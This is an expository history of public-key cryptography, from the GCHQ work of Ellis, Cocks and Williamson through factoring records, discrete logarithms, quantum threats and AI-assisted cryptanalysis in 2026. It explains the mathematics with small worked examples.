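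The method worked only over short wires and nobody used it. It interested Ellis because an eavesdropper could connect an identical telephone at the same point and still hear nothing useful. If she added her own noise, she would only spoil the call and reveal her presence. The recipient needed no shared secret because he took part in the encryption.

### Three tables

Ellis wondered whether digital messages could work the same way. He recalled that the question came to him in bed one night and that he proved it possible within a few minutes. Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, treated a cipher machine as a look-up table. Whatever goes on inside a machine, it gives a fixed output for each input, so one could in principle list them all. Conversely, any table that one could write down describes a possible machine. He needed three tables, and the eavesdropper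 could have copies of all of them:

- M1 turns the recipient's secret key, k, into a number x, which he sends to the sender.
- M2 turns x and the message, p, into the encrypted message, z.
- M3 turns k and z back into p.

Suppose that keys and messages run only from 1 to 4. M1 turns the keys 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 3, 1, 4 and 2, and M2 gives these values of z:

| Message p | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
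|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Bob picks the key 1, looks it up in M1 and sends Alice the result, 3. To send him the message 4, Alice looks along row 4 of M2 to the column for x = 3 and sends the 1 she finds there. Bob looks up key 1 and encrypted message 1 in M3, which gives him 4. Whoever prepares the tables can work out M3 from the other two. Key 1 leads to x = 3, so the part of M3 for key 1 is the x = 3 column of M2 read backwards, from z to p.

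Eve has heard 3 and 1. She can search the x = 3 column of M2 for a 1, or search M1 for the key that gives 3. Either search takes at most four steps here. If keys and messages have 100 binary digits and the tables are in random order, either search takes up to 2^100 steps, about 10^30.

Ellis anticipated the objection that his argument was inconsistent, because it treats 2^100 steps as too many for Eve while giving the honest users a table with 2^200 entries. He replied that nobody would build the table. It only defines what a machine has to do, and a real machine might produce the same outputs by a short calculation. He had not shown that such a calculation existed, but he had shown that non-secret encryption was possible in principle, so the only remaining obstacle was the amount of storage and computation it required.

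The report also advised senders to pad predictable messages with random material, as modern versions of RSA do, so that an eavesdropper could not test guesses about their contents.

### Why the idea stalled

GCHQ now had a precise specification and no way to meet it. M1 was easy, because any good generator of random-looking digits would do, and M2 was no harder by itself. The difficulty was finding a pair for which a usable M3 also existed. Ellis wrote in 1970 that his attempts had been "tantalisingly near to success at times". Cocks (2008) reports in his lecture slides, *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, that the chief mathematician had no objection in principle but could not think of an implementation. Several studies by mathematicians and engineers between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful.

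Ellis, who had trained as a physicist, said he left the practical side to others because of "the weakness of my number theory". This explains his own failure well enough, but not why the mathematicians failed too. Some of them may not have tried very hard. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that some thought the idea crazy and assumed there was a reason it couldn't work. Ellis himself worried that they might be trying to break "some subtle law of mathematics".

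### Cocks's note of November 1973

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973. He had studied at Cambridge and begun a doctorate in number theory at Oxford under Bryan Birch, but left because he didn't want to spend three years getting to the point where he could do something useful. About six weeks after he arrived, his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's idea because it was interesting, without expecting him to solve it. Patterson described it in mathematical terms, and Cocks saw that he needed a function that was easy to compute but hard to reverse. Because he had worked in number theory, he thought of multiplying primes.

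Cocks told Singh that the work took him no more than half an hour. In the Chalkdust interview, he said he worked on the problem at home that evening and had the basis of a method overnight. By either account, he took less than a day to solve a problem his colleagues had failed to solve for more than three years.

Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, needed only about a page. With Bob's two primes from the RSA example, 47 and 59, the method works as follows:

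- Bob sends Alice their product, N = 2,773.
- Alice raises her message to the power N (mod N). If the message is 920, she gets 920^2,773 = 2,382 (mod 2,773).
- Bob uses Euclid's algorithm to find two secret exponents. The first is 21, because 47 × 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 58. The second is 39, because 59 × 39 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 46.
- He computes 2,382^21 = 35 (mod 59) and 2,382^39 = 27 (mod 47).
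- Only one number below 2,773 leaves both of those remainders, and it is 920.

The method works because, by Fermat's little theorem, raising a number to the power 59 leaves it unchanged (mod 59). Raising it to the power 47 × 59 is therefore the same (mod 59) as raising it to the power 47. Bob then raises the result to the power 21, which recovers the original number (mod 59). The same argument works with the primes exchanged.

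In RSA, Bob chooses the public exponent, e. Cocks's method is RSA with e = N. Bob could decrypt in a single step with an ordinary RSA secret exponent, which here would be 2,109. Such an exponent exists exactly when neither prime divides the other minus 1, a condition Cocks required.

Fixing e in this way makes encryption slower. Alice needs 17 multiplications to raise 920 to the power 2,773, compared with five for the power 17, and the gap widens as the modulus grows. However, Cocks's note already included the faster decryption method, which works with each prime separately.

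Cocks estimated that factoring N would take an eavesdropper about N^(1/4) steps, ignoring smaller factors. That is 10^25 steps for a 100-digit N and 10^50 for a 200-digit N. Encrypting and decrypting would take only about the square or cube of the length of N in steps. Like the MIT group, he had no proof that the eavesdropper couldn't do better. He noticed that collecting messages along with their encrypted versions wouldn't help her, because she could make as many such pairs as she liked.

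Ellis observed that the scheme fits his 1970 model exactly. The secret key is the pair of primes, x is N, and a single multiplication takes the place of M1, the table that nobody could have built. Cocks's success therefore owed much to how well Ellis had posed the problem. Cocks also thought he might have disappointed Hardy by using a theorem of Fermat's to make a cipher for the armed forces.

### Williamson's two schemes

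Cocks explained his method to Malcolm Williamson, an old school friend who had just joined GCHQ. Williamson didn't believe it. He took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a mistake. He found a different method instead, which he described in a note dated 21 January 1974, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974).

His one-way function came from cipher machines. Many of them used shift registers, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step the digits move along one place, and the machine fills the empty cell with the sum (mod 2) of some of the old digits. GCHQ's cryptographers already knew the "distance problem" of finding how many steps separate two given states of a register. The states can be treated as elements of a finite field, with each step multiplying the state by a fixed element. The number of steps is therefore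 an exponent, and finding it means computing a discrete logarithm.

Ellis explains the method with ordinary remainders. With modulus 23, Alice can send Bob the number 5 like this:

- Alice raises 5 to her secret exponent, 3, and sends the result, 10.
- Bob raises 10 to his secret exponent, 5, and sends back 19.
- Alice removes her exponent by raising 19 to the power 15, and sends 20.
- Bob removes his exponent by raising 20 to the power 9, and gets 5.

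Raising to the power 15 undoes raising to the power 3, as in Pohlig and Hellman's cipher, and 9 undoes 5 for the same reason. The exchange works as if Alice sent a box with her padlock on it, Bob added his own and returned it, and each then took off their own lock. Ellis had thought of an exchange like this, but it needed two ciphers that could be removed in either order.

Eve has heard 10, 19 and 20. If she can compute discrete logarithms to the base 5, she gets 3, 15 and 5. She then calculates 3 × 5 / 15 = 1, so the message is 5^1. Williamson gave this attack in general form. He added that breaking his scheme did not seem to require the ability to compute discrete logarithms. The argument for Diffie–Hellman has the same gap.

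Williamson's second scheme is Diffie–Hellman key exchange. He described it in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* on 10 August 1976 (Williamson, 1976), after Hellman had found his own version in May. Cocks dates Williamson's idea to autumn 1974, and Ellis also says that Williamson wrote it up much later than he thought of it. The British claim to have been first therefore rests on a dated note for RSA but on colleagues' recollections for Diffie–Hellman. Singh obscures this difference by treating the method that Williamson found in those five hours as Diffie–Hellman.

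### Why GCHQ did not use it

Ellis had been looking for a way to save money, and non-secret encryption would have cost more than it saved. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key. Purpose-built hardware could have matched the speed of a telegraph. Cocks says that GCHQ seriously considered building it and concluded, correctly for the time, that it was too expensive. Hannigan (2016), then GCHQ's director, also blamed the high cost of processing in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech at MIT.

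Authentication was another worry. Ellis had recognised in 1970 that Eve could succeed by posing as the recipient, provided she also kept the real recipient off the line. According to Cocks's slides, Ellis found a solution in Diffie and Hellman's first paper on public keys, from January 1976.

Williamson wrote in 1976 that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", because he could not prove that his method was safe. He conceded that nobody had such a proof for GCHQ's ordinary ciphers either. He knew of open research on how many operations a calculation requires, and regretted that he lacked the background to understand it.

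### What the British saw in it

Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, accepted that GCHQ had found the mathematics first but argued that the agency never understood its importance. In his view, soldiers have no need to exchange keys with strangers, so the British did not see their invention as a solution to key management, and they did not think of digital signatures.

Schneier is wrong about key management. The history by Ellis that he was discussing begins with the armed forces' trouble with keys. In his 1970 report, Ellis called remote key setting "one very profitable use" of non-secret encryption, and Williamson proposed that the two ends compute the same number and use it as the key to an ordinary cipher.

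Schneier's argument about strangers is stronger. Williamson noticed that if the two ends of a link each send several numbers, every pairing of one end's numbers with the other's gives a different key, so ten numbers in each direction would give a hundred keys. He saw this as a way to send fewer digits, and suspected that it was too good to be true. Diffie and Hellman's public directory relies on the same fact. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson wrote about a sender and a recipient, or the two ends of a link, and did not propose a directory.

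He also appears to be right about signatures, judging by what GCHQ has released. The three men did not mention signatures in their notes, and Ellis left them out of his history, which he wrote eleven years after *New Directions in Cryptography*. Cocks's method could have produced them just as RSA does. Ellis remarked that RSA uses the same process in both directions, but the only advantage he mentioned was simpler equipment. One possible reason is that a military signals officer seldom has to prove to a court who sent an order, as a stockbroker might.

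### What the NSA knew

GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with its intelligence allies. The earliest American document in Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, is a memorandum of 15 October 1976. Andrew Arenth wrote it to assess the damage done by Diffie and Hellman, and gave it the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". He traced the method based on logarithms to a top-secret paper Williamson had written in 1974. At least one office of the NSA therefore knew of the British work by 1976, several years earlier than Singh suggests.

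As NSA director, Bobby Ray Inman went further and claimed in a speech that the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Campbell reported in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* in 1999 that nobody had substantiated this, and suggested that Inman might have been thinking of the British discovery. Arenth's memorandum fits that explanation, since an earlier American invention would have been relevant to his assessment. It doesn't settle the matter, because an official in a secret agency may not know what other parts of it have done.

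In 1993, Jim Frazer, a retired NSA official, traced public-key cryptography even further back, to a memorandum about locks for nuclear weapons that President Kennedy signed in June 1962. But conventional ciphers can control such locks, and the declassified text does not show that anyone had thought of public keys.

### Secrecy until 1997

Ellis wrote that most scientists gain by publishing, but that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it. GCHQ's managers also thought they could not patent the work, because a patent would reveal it and because it was unclear whether mathematical methods were patentable. After Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent, Williamson wanted to go public and block them, but his superiors refused.

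GCHQ considered publishing in 1984, partly to win customers outside the government. According to Richard Walton, one of Ellis's colleagues, it dropped the plan because of the scandal over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired intelligence officer. Secrecy had become awkward by 1997 because Cocks was due to present new, unclassified work on RSA at a conference, where someone might have asked whether he had invented RSA. Ellis died on 25 November, a few weeks before GCHQ put the papers on the web in mid-December. Blaze (1997) had told other cryptographers about them by 16 December, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, and Cocks gave his talk two days later.

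Historians were uneasy because GCHQ released only retyped text. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that without the originals nobody could rule out that someone had improved the wording or dates. Hannigan partly addressed this concern in 2016 by releasing facsimiles of Ellis's 1970 papers. The scanned pages of Ellis's *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, stamped SECRET, closely match the text on the web. Arenth's memorandum supports the date of Williamson's first scheme.

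### GCHQ compared with Stanford and MIT

The two groups reached the same two schemes, though in the opposite order, which suggests that someone was likely to find them once the problem was clear. Posing the problem was harder, because Ellis, Merkle and Diffie each had to doubt something that other cryptographers considered obvious. None of them used number theory to do this. There were also other possible answers, such as the knapsack scheme, which Ellis says nobody at GCHQ anticipated.

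GCHQ had a well-posed problem, and mathematicians to work on it, for nearly four years before Cocks, a newcomer from number theory, solved it in a day. Fermat's theorem and Euclid's algorithm were already in textbooks, so Cocks probably relied more on the habit of thinking about primes he brought from Oxford than on any recent result. He was also lucky, and credits his success to being in the right place and having the problem explained in the right way. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman took months over the same step, although Adleman also knew number theory.

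GCHQ itself lost the most by not publishing. Campbell points out that Williamson could ask only people with security clearance about his doubts, whereas an academic could have asked the best people in the world. Other parts of the defence world also missed out. A leading American designer of systems for verifying arms treaties first read about public-key cryptography in *Scientific American*, where Cocks also learned about RSA. By 1986, RSA was protecting instruments around a Soviet nuclear test site.

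Publishing in 1973 might not have brought public-key cryptography into use much sooner. Computers would have been just as slow, and Cocks dates the first commercial products to about 1985, eight years after RSA. But outsiders could have immediately started looking for weaknesses and inventing digital signatures.

Diffie heard rumours of the British work and visited Ellis in Cheltenham in September 1982. In Singh's account, Diffie asked Ellis how he had invented public-key cryptography, and Ellis eventually whispered that "you people did much more with it than we did". Bomgardner summarises Ellis's classified report of the evening, in which Ellis replies "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Ellis may have left out the whispered remark because the report was for his employers.

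## How the difficulty of factoring came to be measured

Anyone who wants to use RSA has to decide how many digits the primes should have. The theorems of Fermat and Euler don't help, because they hold for 47 and 59 as well as for primes of a hundred digits. The right size depends on how fast an attacker can factor, and early estimates differed enormously. In 1973 Cocks expected a 100-digit number to take about 10^25 steps. Five years later Rivest, Shamir and Adleman estimated 2.3 × 10^15, roughly four billion times fewer, because they knew of a better, unpublished method by Richard Schroeppel. At a million steps a second, that would take 74 years. A desktop processor can now factor a 100-digit challenge number in about an hour and a half, according to Stamm-Wilbrandt, who has timed several such calculations.

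### A pastime with machines

Before RSA, factoring large numbers interested only a few enthusiasts. Derrick Norman Lehmer of Berkeley factored Jevons's number in 1903 and published a table of factors for numbers up to ten million in 1909. His son, Derrick Henry Lehmer, built factoring machines. The first, in the 1920s, used bicycle chains, and one from 1932 used gears and a beam of light.

The machines sped up searches like Fermat's for an x that makes x² − n a square. Squares leave only certain remainders when divided by a given number. Divided by 7, a square leaves 0, 1, 2 or 4, so any x for which x² − n leaves 3, 5 or 6 can be ruled out. Lehmer assigned a gear to each small modulus and drilled holes at the positions of the x values that modulus did not rule out. When holes in all the gears lined up, light reached a photoelectric cell and the machine stopped. It could check about 5,000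 values of x a second.

People tried to factor numbers of special forms mostly out of curiosity. Fermat believed that 2^32 + 1 and 2^128 + 1 were both prime. Euler found a factor of the first in 1732. By 1905 mathematicians knew that the second, which has 39 digits, was composite, but nobody could factor it until 1970, when Michael Morrison and John Brillhart did so on an IBM computer in Los Angeles. They used continued fractions, a way of approximating a square root by ordinary fractions, to produce numbers small enough to factor easily. D. H. Lehmer and R. E. Powers had described the idea in 1931, but the method fails too often to be appealing for calculation by hand.

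At that time, a difficult 20-digit number was near the limit of what anyone could factor. By 1980, factoring 50-digit numbers had become routine, and well-funded organizations had a reason to care about it. In 1984, a group at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs American nuclear weapons, wanted to know whether RSA was safe and used a Cray supercomputer to factor a 69-digit divisor of 2^251 − 1. Fermat had studied numbers of the form 2^n − 1 because of their connection to perfect numbers.

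### Two squares with the same remainder

Morrison and Brillhart's method and its successors all relax Fermat's condition, a step that the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik proposed in the 1920s. Fermat looked for two squares that differ by exactly n, but Kraitchik needed only a difference that is a multiple of n, written x² ≡ y² (mod n). In that case n divides (x − y)(x + y). Unless n divides one of the brackets, each shares a factor with n that Euclid's algorithm can find.

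Take n = 4,181. The first square above it is 65², and the first three values of x give:

| x | x² − 4,181 | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 44 | 2² × 11 |
| 66 | 175 | 5² × 7 |
| 67 | 308 | 2² × 7 × 11 |

None of the differences is a square. But 7 and 11 each occur twice in the table, so the product of all three differences is a square, namely 1,540². The rest is short:

- 65 × 66 × 67 = 287,430 = 3,122 (mod 4,181), so 3,122² = 1,540² (mod 4,181).
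- 3,122 − 1,540 = 1,582, and Euclid's algorithm finds that 1,582 and 4,181 share the factor 113.
- 4,181 / 113 = 37.

Fermat's shortcut would not have succeeded until the eleventh attempt, at x = 75. The saving is small here but becomes enormous for large n.

To factor a large number n, one lists some small primes and collects values of x for which x² − n has no other prime factors. For each x, a computer records whether each prime occurs an even or an odd number of times in x² − n. Once there are more values of x than primes, some selection of the x² − n values must have a product in which every prime occurs an even number of times, and standard linear algebra finds it. If that selection gives a useless answer, such as x = y, one tries another.

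### The quadratic sieve and the number field sieve

Most of the work goes into finding suitable values of x. In 1981 the American number theorist Carl Pomerance devised the quadratic sieve, which avoids testing candidates one by one. In the example, 7 divides the differences for 66 and 67, so it also divides those for 73 and 74, for 80 and 81, and so on, because adding 7 to x doesn't change the remainder. A computer can run through a long row of values of x, marking every seventh one from each starting point, then do the same for 11 and each other prime on the list, and keep the values that collect enough marks.

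The number field sieve makes the numbers themselves smaller. The British mathematician John Pollard first tried it in 1988 on Morrison and Brillhart's number, n = 2^128 + 1. Twice that number is m³ + 2, where m = 2^43, so m³ = −2 (mod n). Pollard introduced a new number, α, whose cube is exactly −2. It therefore behaves like m in calculations modulo n. He then looked for pairs of small whole numbers a and b for which two quantities both split into small primes:

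- a + bm, an ordinary whole number of about 14 digits
- a + bα, whose size mathematicians measure by its norm, here a³ − 2b³, which is smaller still

Multiplying the right pairs gives a square on each side, and replacing α with m turns them into x² ≡ y² (mod n). The quadratic sieve would have had to factor numbers of 20 digits or more, which are much less likely to have only small prime factors. By the early 1990s others had extended the method to numbers without such a convenient form.

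Numbers like a + bα do not always factor uniquely, as whole numbers do. With √−5 allowed, for instance, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be split further. Ernst Kummer and Richard Dedekind solved this problem in the nineteenth century with the theory that led to modern algebraic number theory. Kummer was interested in extending quadratic reciprocity and in Fermat's last theorem. His successors' mathematics is much deeper than anything in the RSA paper, and its main effect on RSA has been that users choose longer keys.

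The quadratic sieve takes about exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)) steps, where exp is the inverse of ln. *On Incentives and Cryptanalysis* (Heninger, 2024) gives the number of steps for the number field sieve as exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)), ignoring smaller terms. Doubling the length of n from 100 digits to 200 makes trial division take 10^50 times as long, the quadratic sieve about 50 million times as long, and the number field sieve about 600,000 times as long. The running times of the two sieves are unproven. They rely on plausible assumptions about how often numbers split into small primes, which experiments have so far supported.

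### The records

In August 1977 Martin Gardner described RSA in *Scientific American* and printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit modulus. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman offered $100 to whoever could decrypt it. Gardner told his readers that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years.

The 129-digit number went unfactored for 17 years. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland organised about 600 volunteers, who ran the quadratic sieve on some 1,600 computers for eight months. In April 1994 they announced the decrypted message, "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage." The formula in the RSA paper had given a much better estimate of the work than the magazine had, though people often tell this story as a lesson about overconfidence. For 129 digits the formula gives about 19,000 years at a million steps a second, and the volunteers used the equivalent of about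 5,000 years at a million instructions a second. The magazine's figure of quadrillions of years was a mistake, and the volunteers finished in eight months because they had many fast machines.

In 1991 the company that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had founded published a list of numbers and offered cash prizes for factoring them, as Hall recounts in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. The largest prize eventually reached $200,000. The company ended the contest in 2007, but people kept working through the list. Some of the numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits (binary digits), so RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-250.

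| Number | Bits | Date | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 | April 1994 | 1,600 computers for eight months |
| RSA-155 | 512 | 1999 | 1 core-year |
| RSA-768 | 768 | 2009 | 1,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 30 GPU-years |

A core-year is one year of computing on one core of a modern processor. At the cloud prices that Heninger used in 2024, repeating the 1999 calculation would cost about $90 and repeating the 2020 one about $240,000. The RSA paper recommended a 200-digit modulus and estimated that factoring it would take 3.8 billion years. A modulus of that size was factored in 2005.

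The two latest records used graphics processors (GPUs). Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the company's AI model Claude and published the two primes (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude adapted existing software to run on GPUs and that the calculation took ten days. The anonymous tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes both results to faster engineering, not new mathematics. It also lists RSA-270, which Lu factored in November, but that number is one bit shorter than RSA-896, so it did not set a record.

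People use these records to choose key sizes. In *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), Heninger, who was on the team that factored RSA-250, explains that people must regularly attempt new records to keep the recommendations up to date. The usual minimum is now 2,048 bits. By the formula for the number field sieve, a number that long is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than RSA-896, so factoring it would take a trillion GPU-years. A 1,024-bit number, a common size until the early 2010s, is only about 30 times harder than RSA-896. Factoring it would take 900 GPU-years, or a little over five months on the 2,048 GPUs that Weis had available, which several companies could afford.

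### Discrete logarithms

Diffie and Hellman's estimate for discrete logarithms failed sooner than the estimates for factoring. In 1976 they estimated that finding a discrete logarithm with a 200-bit modulus would take 10^30 operations. Three years later Adleman published a method that needs far fewer.

Index calculus uses a fact that Gauss had relied on for his tables, that multiplying two numbers adds their discrete logarithms. With modulus 101 and base 2, someone who already knows that 2^9 = 7 (mod 101) can find the logarithm of 49, which is 7 × 7, by adding 9 and 9 instead of trying every exponent up to 18. If the target doesn't split into small primes, she can multiply it by the base until it does. Doubling 53 gives 106, or 5 (mod 101), so the logarithm of 53 is one less than that of 5.

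An attacker starts by computing the discrete logarithms of many small primes. This step takes most of the computation, but it depends only on the modulus, so the attacker can reuse the results against everyone who shares that modulus. The number field sieve speeds up this step much as it speeds up factoring. Heninger lists a 2019 discrete logarithm record, for a 795-bit prime, at 3,000 core-years. The same team factored a number of the same length with about a third as much computation.

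In 2013 Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Antoine Joux and Emmanuel Thomé found a much faster way to compute discrete logarithms in finite fields built up from very small ones, such as the field with only 0 and 1. This removed almost all of the problem's difficulty in those fields. Williamson had started from fields of this kind at GCHQ in 1974. The attack does not apply to arithmetic modulo a large prime, which Diffie and Hellman used.

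### Evidence without a proof

Nobody has proved that factoring or finding discrete logarithms is hard. The argument for relying on their difficulty is that many able people have looked for fast methods and failed, and that the running time of the number field sieve has not improved substantially since the early 1990s.

That argument depends on how hard people have tried, and Heninger doubts they have tried very hard. She estimates that research on these two problems receives at most a few hundred thousand dollars a year, while Scott Aaronson estimated spending on quantum computing at around a billion. She found no interest from industry, and she thinks the subject is a poor choice for graduate students because it requires both deep number theory and difficult programming, for an uncertain reward. Thomé told her that researchers could have found the 2013 result five or ten years earlier. He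 and Joux also suspect that there is a quasi-polynomial method for factoring, whose running time would grow only a little faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. If they are right, 2,048-bit keys are unlikely to stay secure for long.

Heninger describes her interviews as unscientific, and people who work on attacks have an obvious reason to want more funding for them. But nobody has a theorem that contradicts Thomé and Joux. Settling P versus NP, the most famous open question about computing, would not provide one either. The question is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports rumours in late November 2026 that AI models were close to settling it. A proof that some of these problems are hard would not show that factoring is hard, because nobody has shown that factoring is among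 the hardest of them, and most experts think it isn't.

RSA's other assumption, that reading a message requires factoring the modulus, has been tested even less. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, September 2026) describes an attack on RSA without the random padding that modern versions add. The attack is not very practical yet. Faster factoring would also break padded RSA, so an attack that works only on unpadded RSA presumably exploits something else.

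### Shor's algorithm

A quantum computer would change the estimates completely. In 1994, the year the 129-digit number was factored, Peter Shor of Bell Labs showed that one could factor numbers and find discrete logarithms quickly. His factoring method finds the length of a cycle of powers.

For Bob's modulus, 2,773, the powers of 2 return to 1 after 1,334 steps. Halfway through the cycle, 2^667 = 471 (mod 2,773), so 471² and 1² are another pair of squares with the same remainder. Subtracting 1 from 471 gives 470, which shares the factor 47 with 2,773, and adding 1 gives 472, which shares the factor 59. Sometimes the cycle has an odd length or its midpoint yields no factor, and one starts again with a different base.

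An ordinary computer has no fast way to find the length of the cycle when the modulus is large. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. It can compute the powers for a huge range of exponents in one pass, but reading the qubits gives only one value at random, which isn't enough to find the length. Shor added a quantum version of the Fourier transform, which makes the outcomes that don't fit the cycle cancel out, so that the length can be worked out from the results of a few runs. For a modulus of n bits, the number of operations grows only slightly faster than n². In 2023 Oded Regev reduced this to about n^1.5, but his method needed more qubits. A year later Seyoon Ragavan and Vinod Vaikuntanathan eliminated most of the extra qubits.

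Real qubits make frequent errors, and correcting them takes hundreds or thousands of physical qubits for each reliable one. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million noisy qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. In February 2026 the startup Iceberg Quantum put the figure below 100,000, using a different error-correcting code. None of these machines has been built. *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number that anyone has factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware, and *New RSA number factored* suggests that even that involved cheating.

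Heninger asked three specialists whether a quantum or an ordinary computer would be first to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number. Wouter Castryck chose the quantum computer and Thomé the ordinary one. Thomas Espitau had thought Shor's original algorithm infeasible because it needs millions of physical qubits, but the recent improvements had changed his mind.

### Retirement dates

Governments are acting before they know who is right, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once a suitable machine exists. Bellovin notes on SMBlog that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas most people don't need their shopping history to stay private that long.

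In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final schedule, according to *Is RSA broken?*. The schedule discourages RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and forbids them after 2035 in the systems it governs. NIST's 2024 draft had also set 2035 as the end for Diffie–Hellman. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that a presidential order earlier that year moved the deadline for completing the federal transition to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029.

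Valsorda points out that the original form of Diffie–Hellman, which works modulo a prime, has mostly disappeared from the web. RSA will take longer to remove. In 2024 Heninger reported that RSA keys were used to identify the server in about 30% of the remote logins her university observed, and in about 90% of web connections using an older version of the standard security protocol.

### Weaknesses found by AI in 2026

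Until the summer of 2026, AI had not publicly changed any of these estimates. In July Anthropic announced that its researchers had used an AI model to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the standard conventional cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected a system in use. On 30 November the company described a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards, but independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. None of these results concerned factoring or discrete logarithms.

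The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December are more serious, because they affect cryptography that people use. Researchers at the two companies found them separately and reported them to the US government. The companies say that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the November attack. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

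They have not said whether the weaknesses concern factoring or discrete logarithms. Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that the attack weakens elliptic curves of about 256 bits and runs on ordinary computers, since the agency mentioned no progress in building quantum ones. The security of those curves depends on a version of the discrete logarithm problem that uses points on a curve instead of remainders. Castryck had already told Heninger in 2024 that he trusted this version less than factoring, because it has more structure for an attacker to use.

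If Valsorda is right, the discovery affects discrete logarithms on curves but not factoring. The Diffie–Hellman settings on the NSA's list are obsolete, so their inclusion is little evidence of new attacks on the original scheme. The main evidence against this reading is Matthew Prince's warning about RSA, which Tsai quotes. Anyone could check Weis's factorization of RSA-896 by multiplying his two primes, but the companies have published nothing comparable about the newer weaknesses, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. For now, people choosing keys have to rely partly on the word of those who know the secret, as customers of the NSA and GCHQ did before 1976.

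## Elliptic curves and lattices as later uses of pure mathematics

The curves that worry Valsorda come from much deeper number theory than RSA does. Fermat and Euler had found the main theorems behind RSA by 1763, and a student can learn them in a week. The public-key methods that have since replaced RSA in many uses rely on mathematics from the 1890s to the 1980s, some of which takes years to learn. The German mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel called number theory a beautiful garden, and Hendrik Lenstra added that "oil was discovered in the garden", as Victor Miller (2015) recounts in *Elliptic Curves and Cryptography*.

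### Adding points on a curve

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. It is not an ellipse, but its name comes from attempts to measure arcs of ellipses, which led mathematicians to functions that turned out to describe these curves.

Cryptographers work only with remainders, in this example those left after dividing by 17. The point (5, 1) is on the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 because 5³ + 2 × 5 + 2 = 137 ≡ 1 (mod 17), and 1² = 1. The curve has 18 such points, plus a "point at infinity" that acts as zero when points are added.

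To add two points, one draws the line through them, finds the third point where it meets the curve, and changes the sign of that point's y. To add a point to itself, one uses the tangent. Remainders give no picture to draw on, but the formulas still work. If the line has slope s, the sum of (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is

x₃ = s² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = s(x₁ − x₃) − y₁.

Doubling (5, 1) goes as follows:

- The slope of the tangent is (3x² + 2) / 2y = 77 / 2. Since 77 = 9 (mod 17), and dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9 (because 2 × 9 = 18 = 1), s = 81 = 13.
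- x₃ = 13² − 5 − 5 = 159 = 6.
- y₃ = 13 × (5 − 6) − 1 = −14 = 3.

So 2 × (5, 1) = (6, 3). Adding (5, 1) repeatedly gives:

| Multiple | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) | (7, 11) | (13, 10) |

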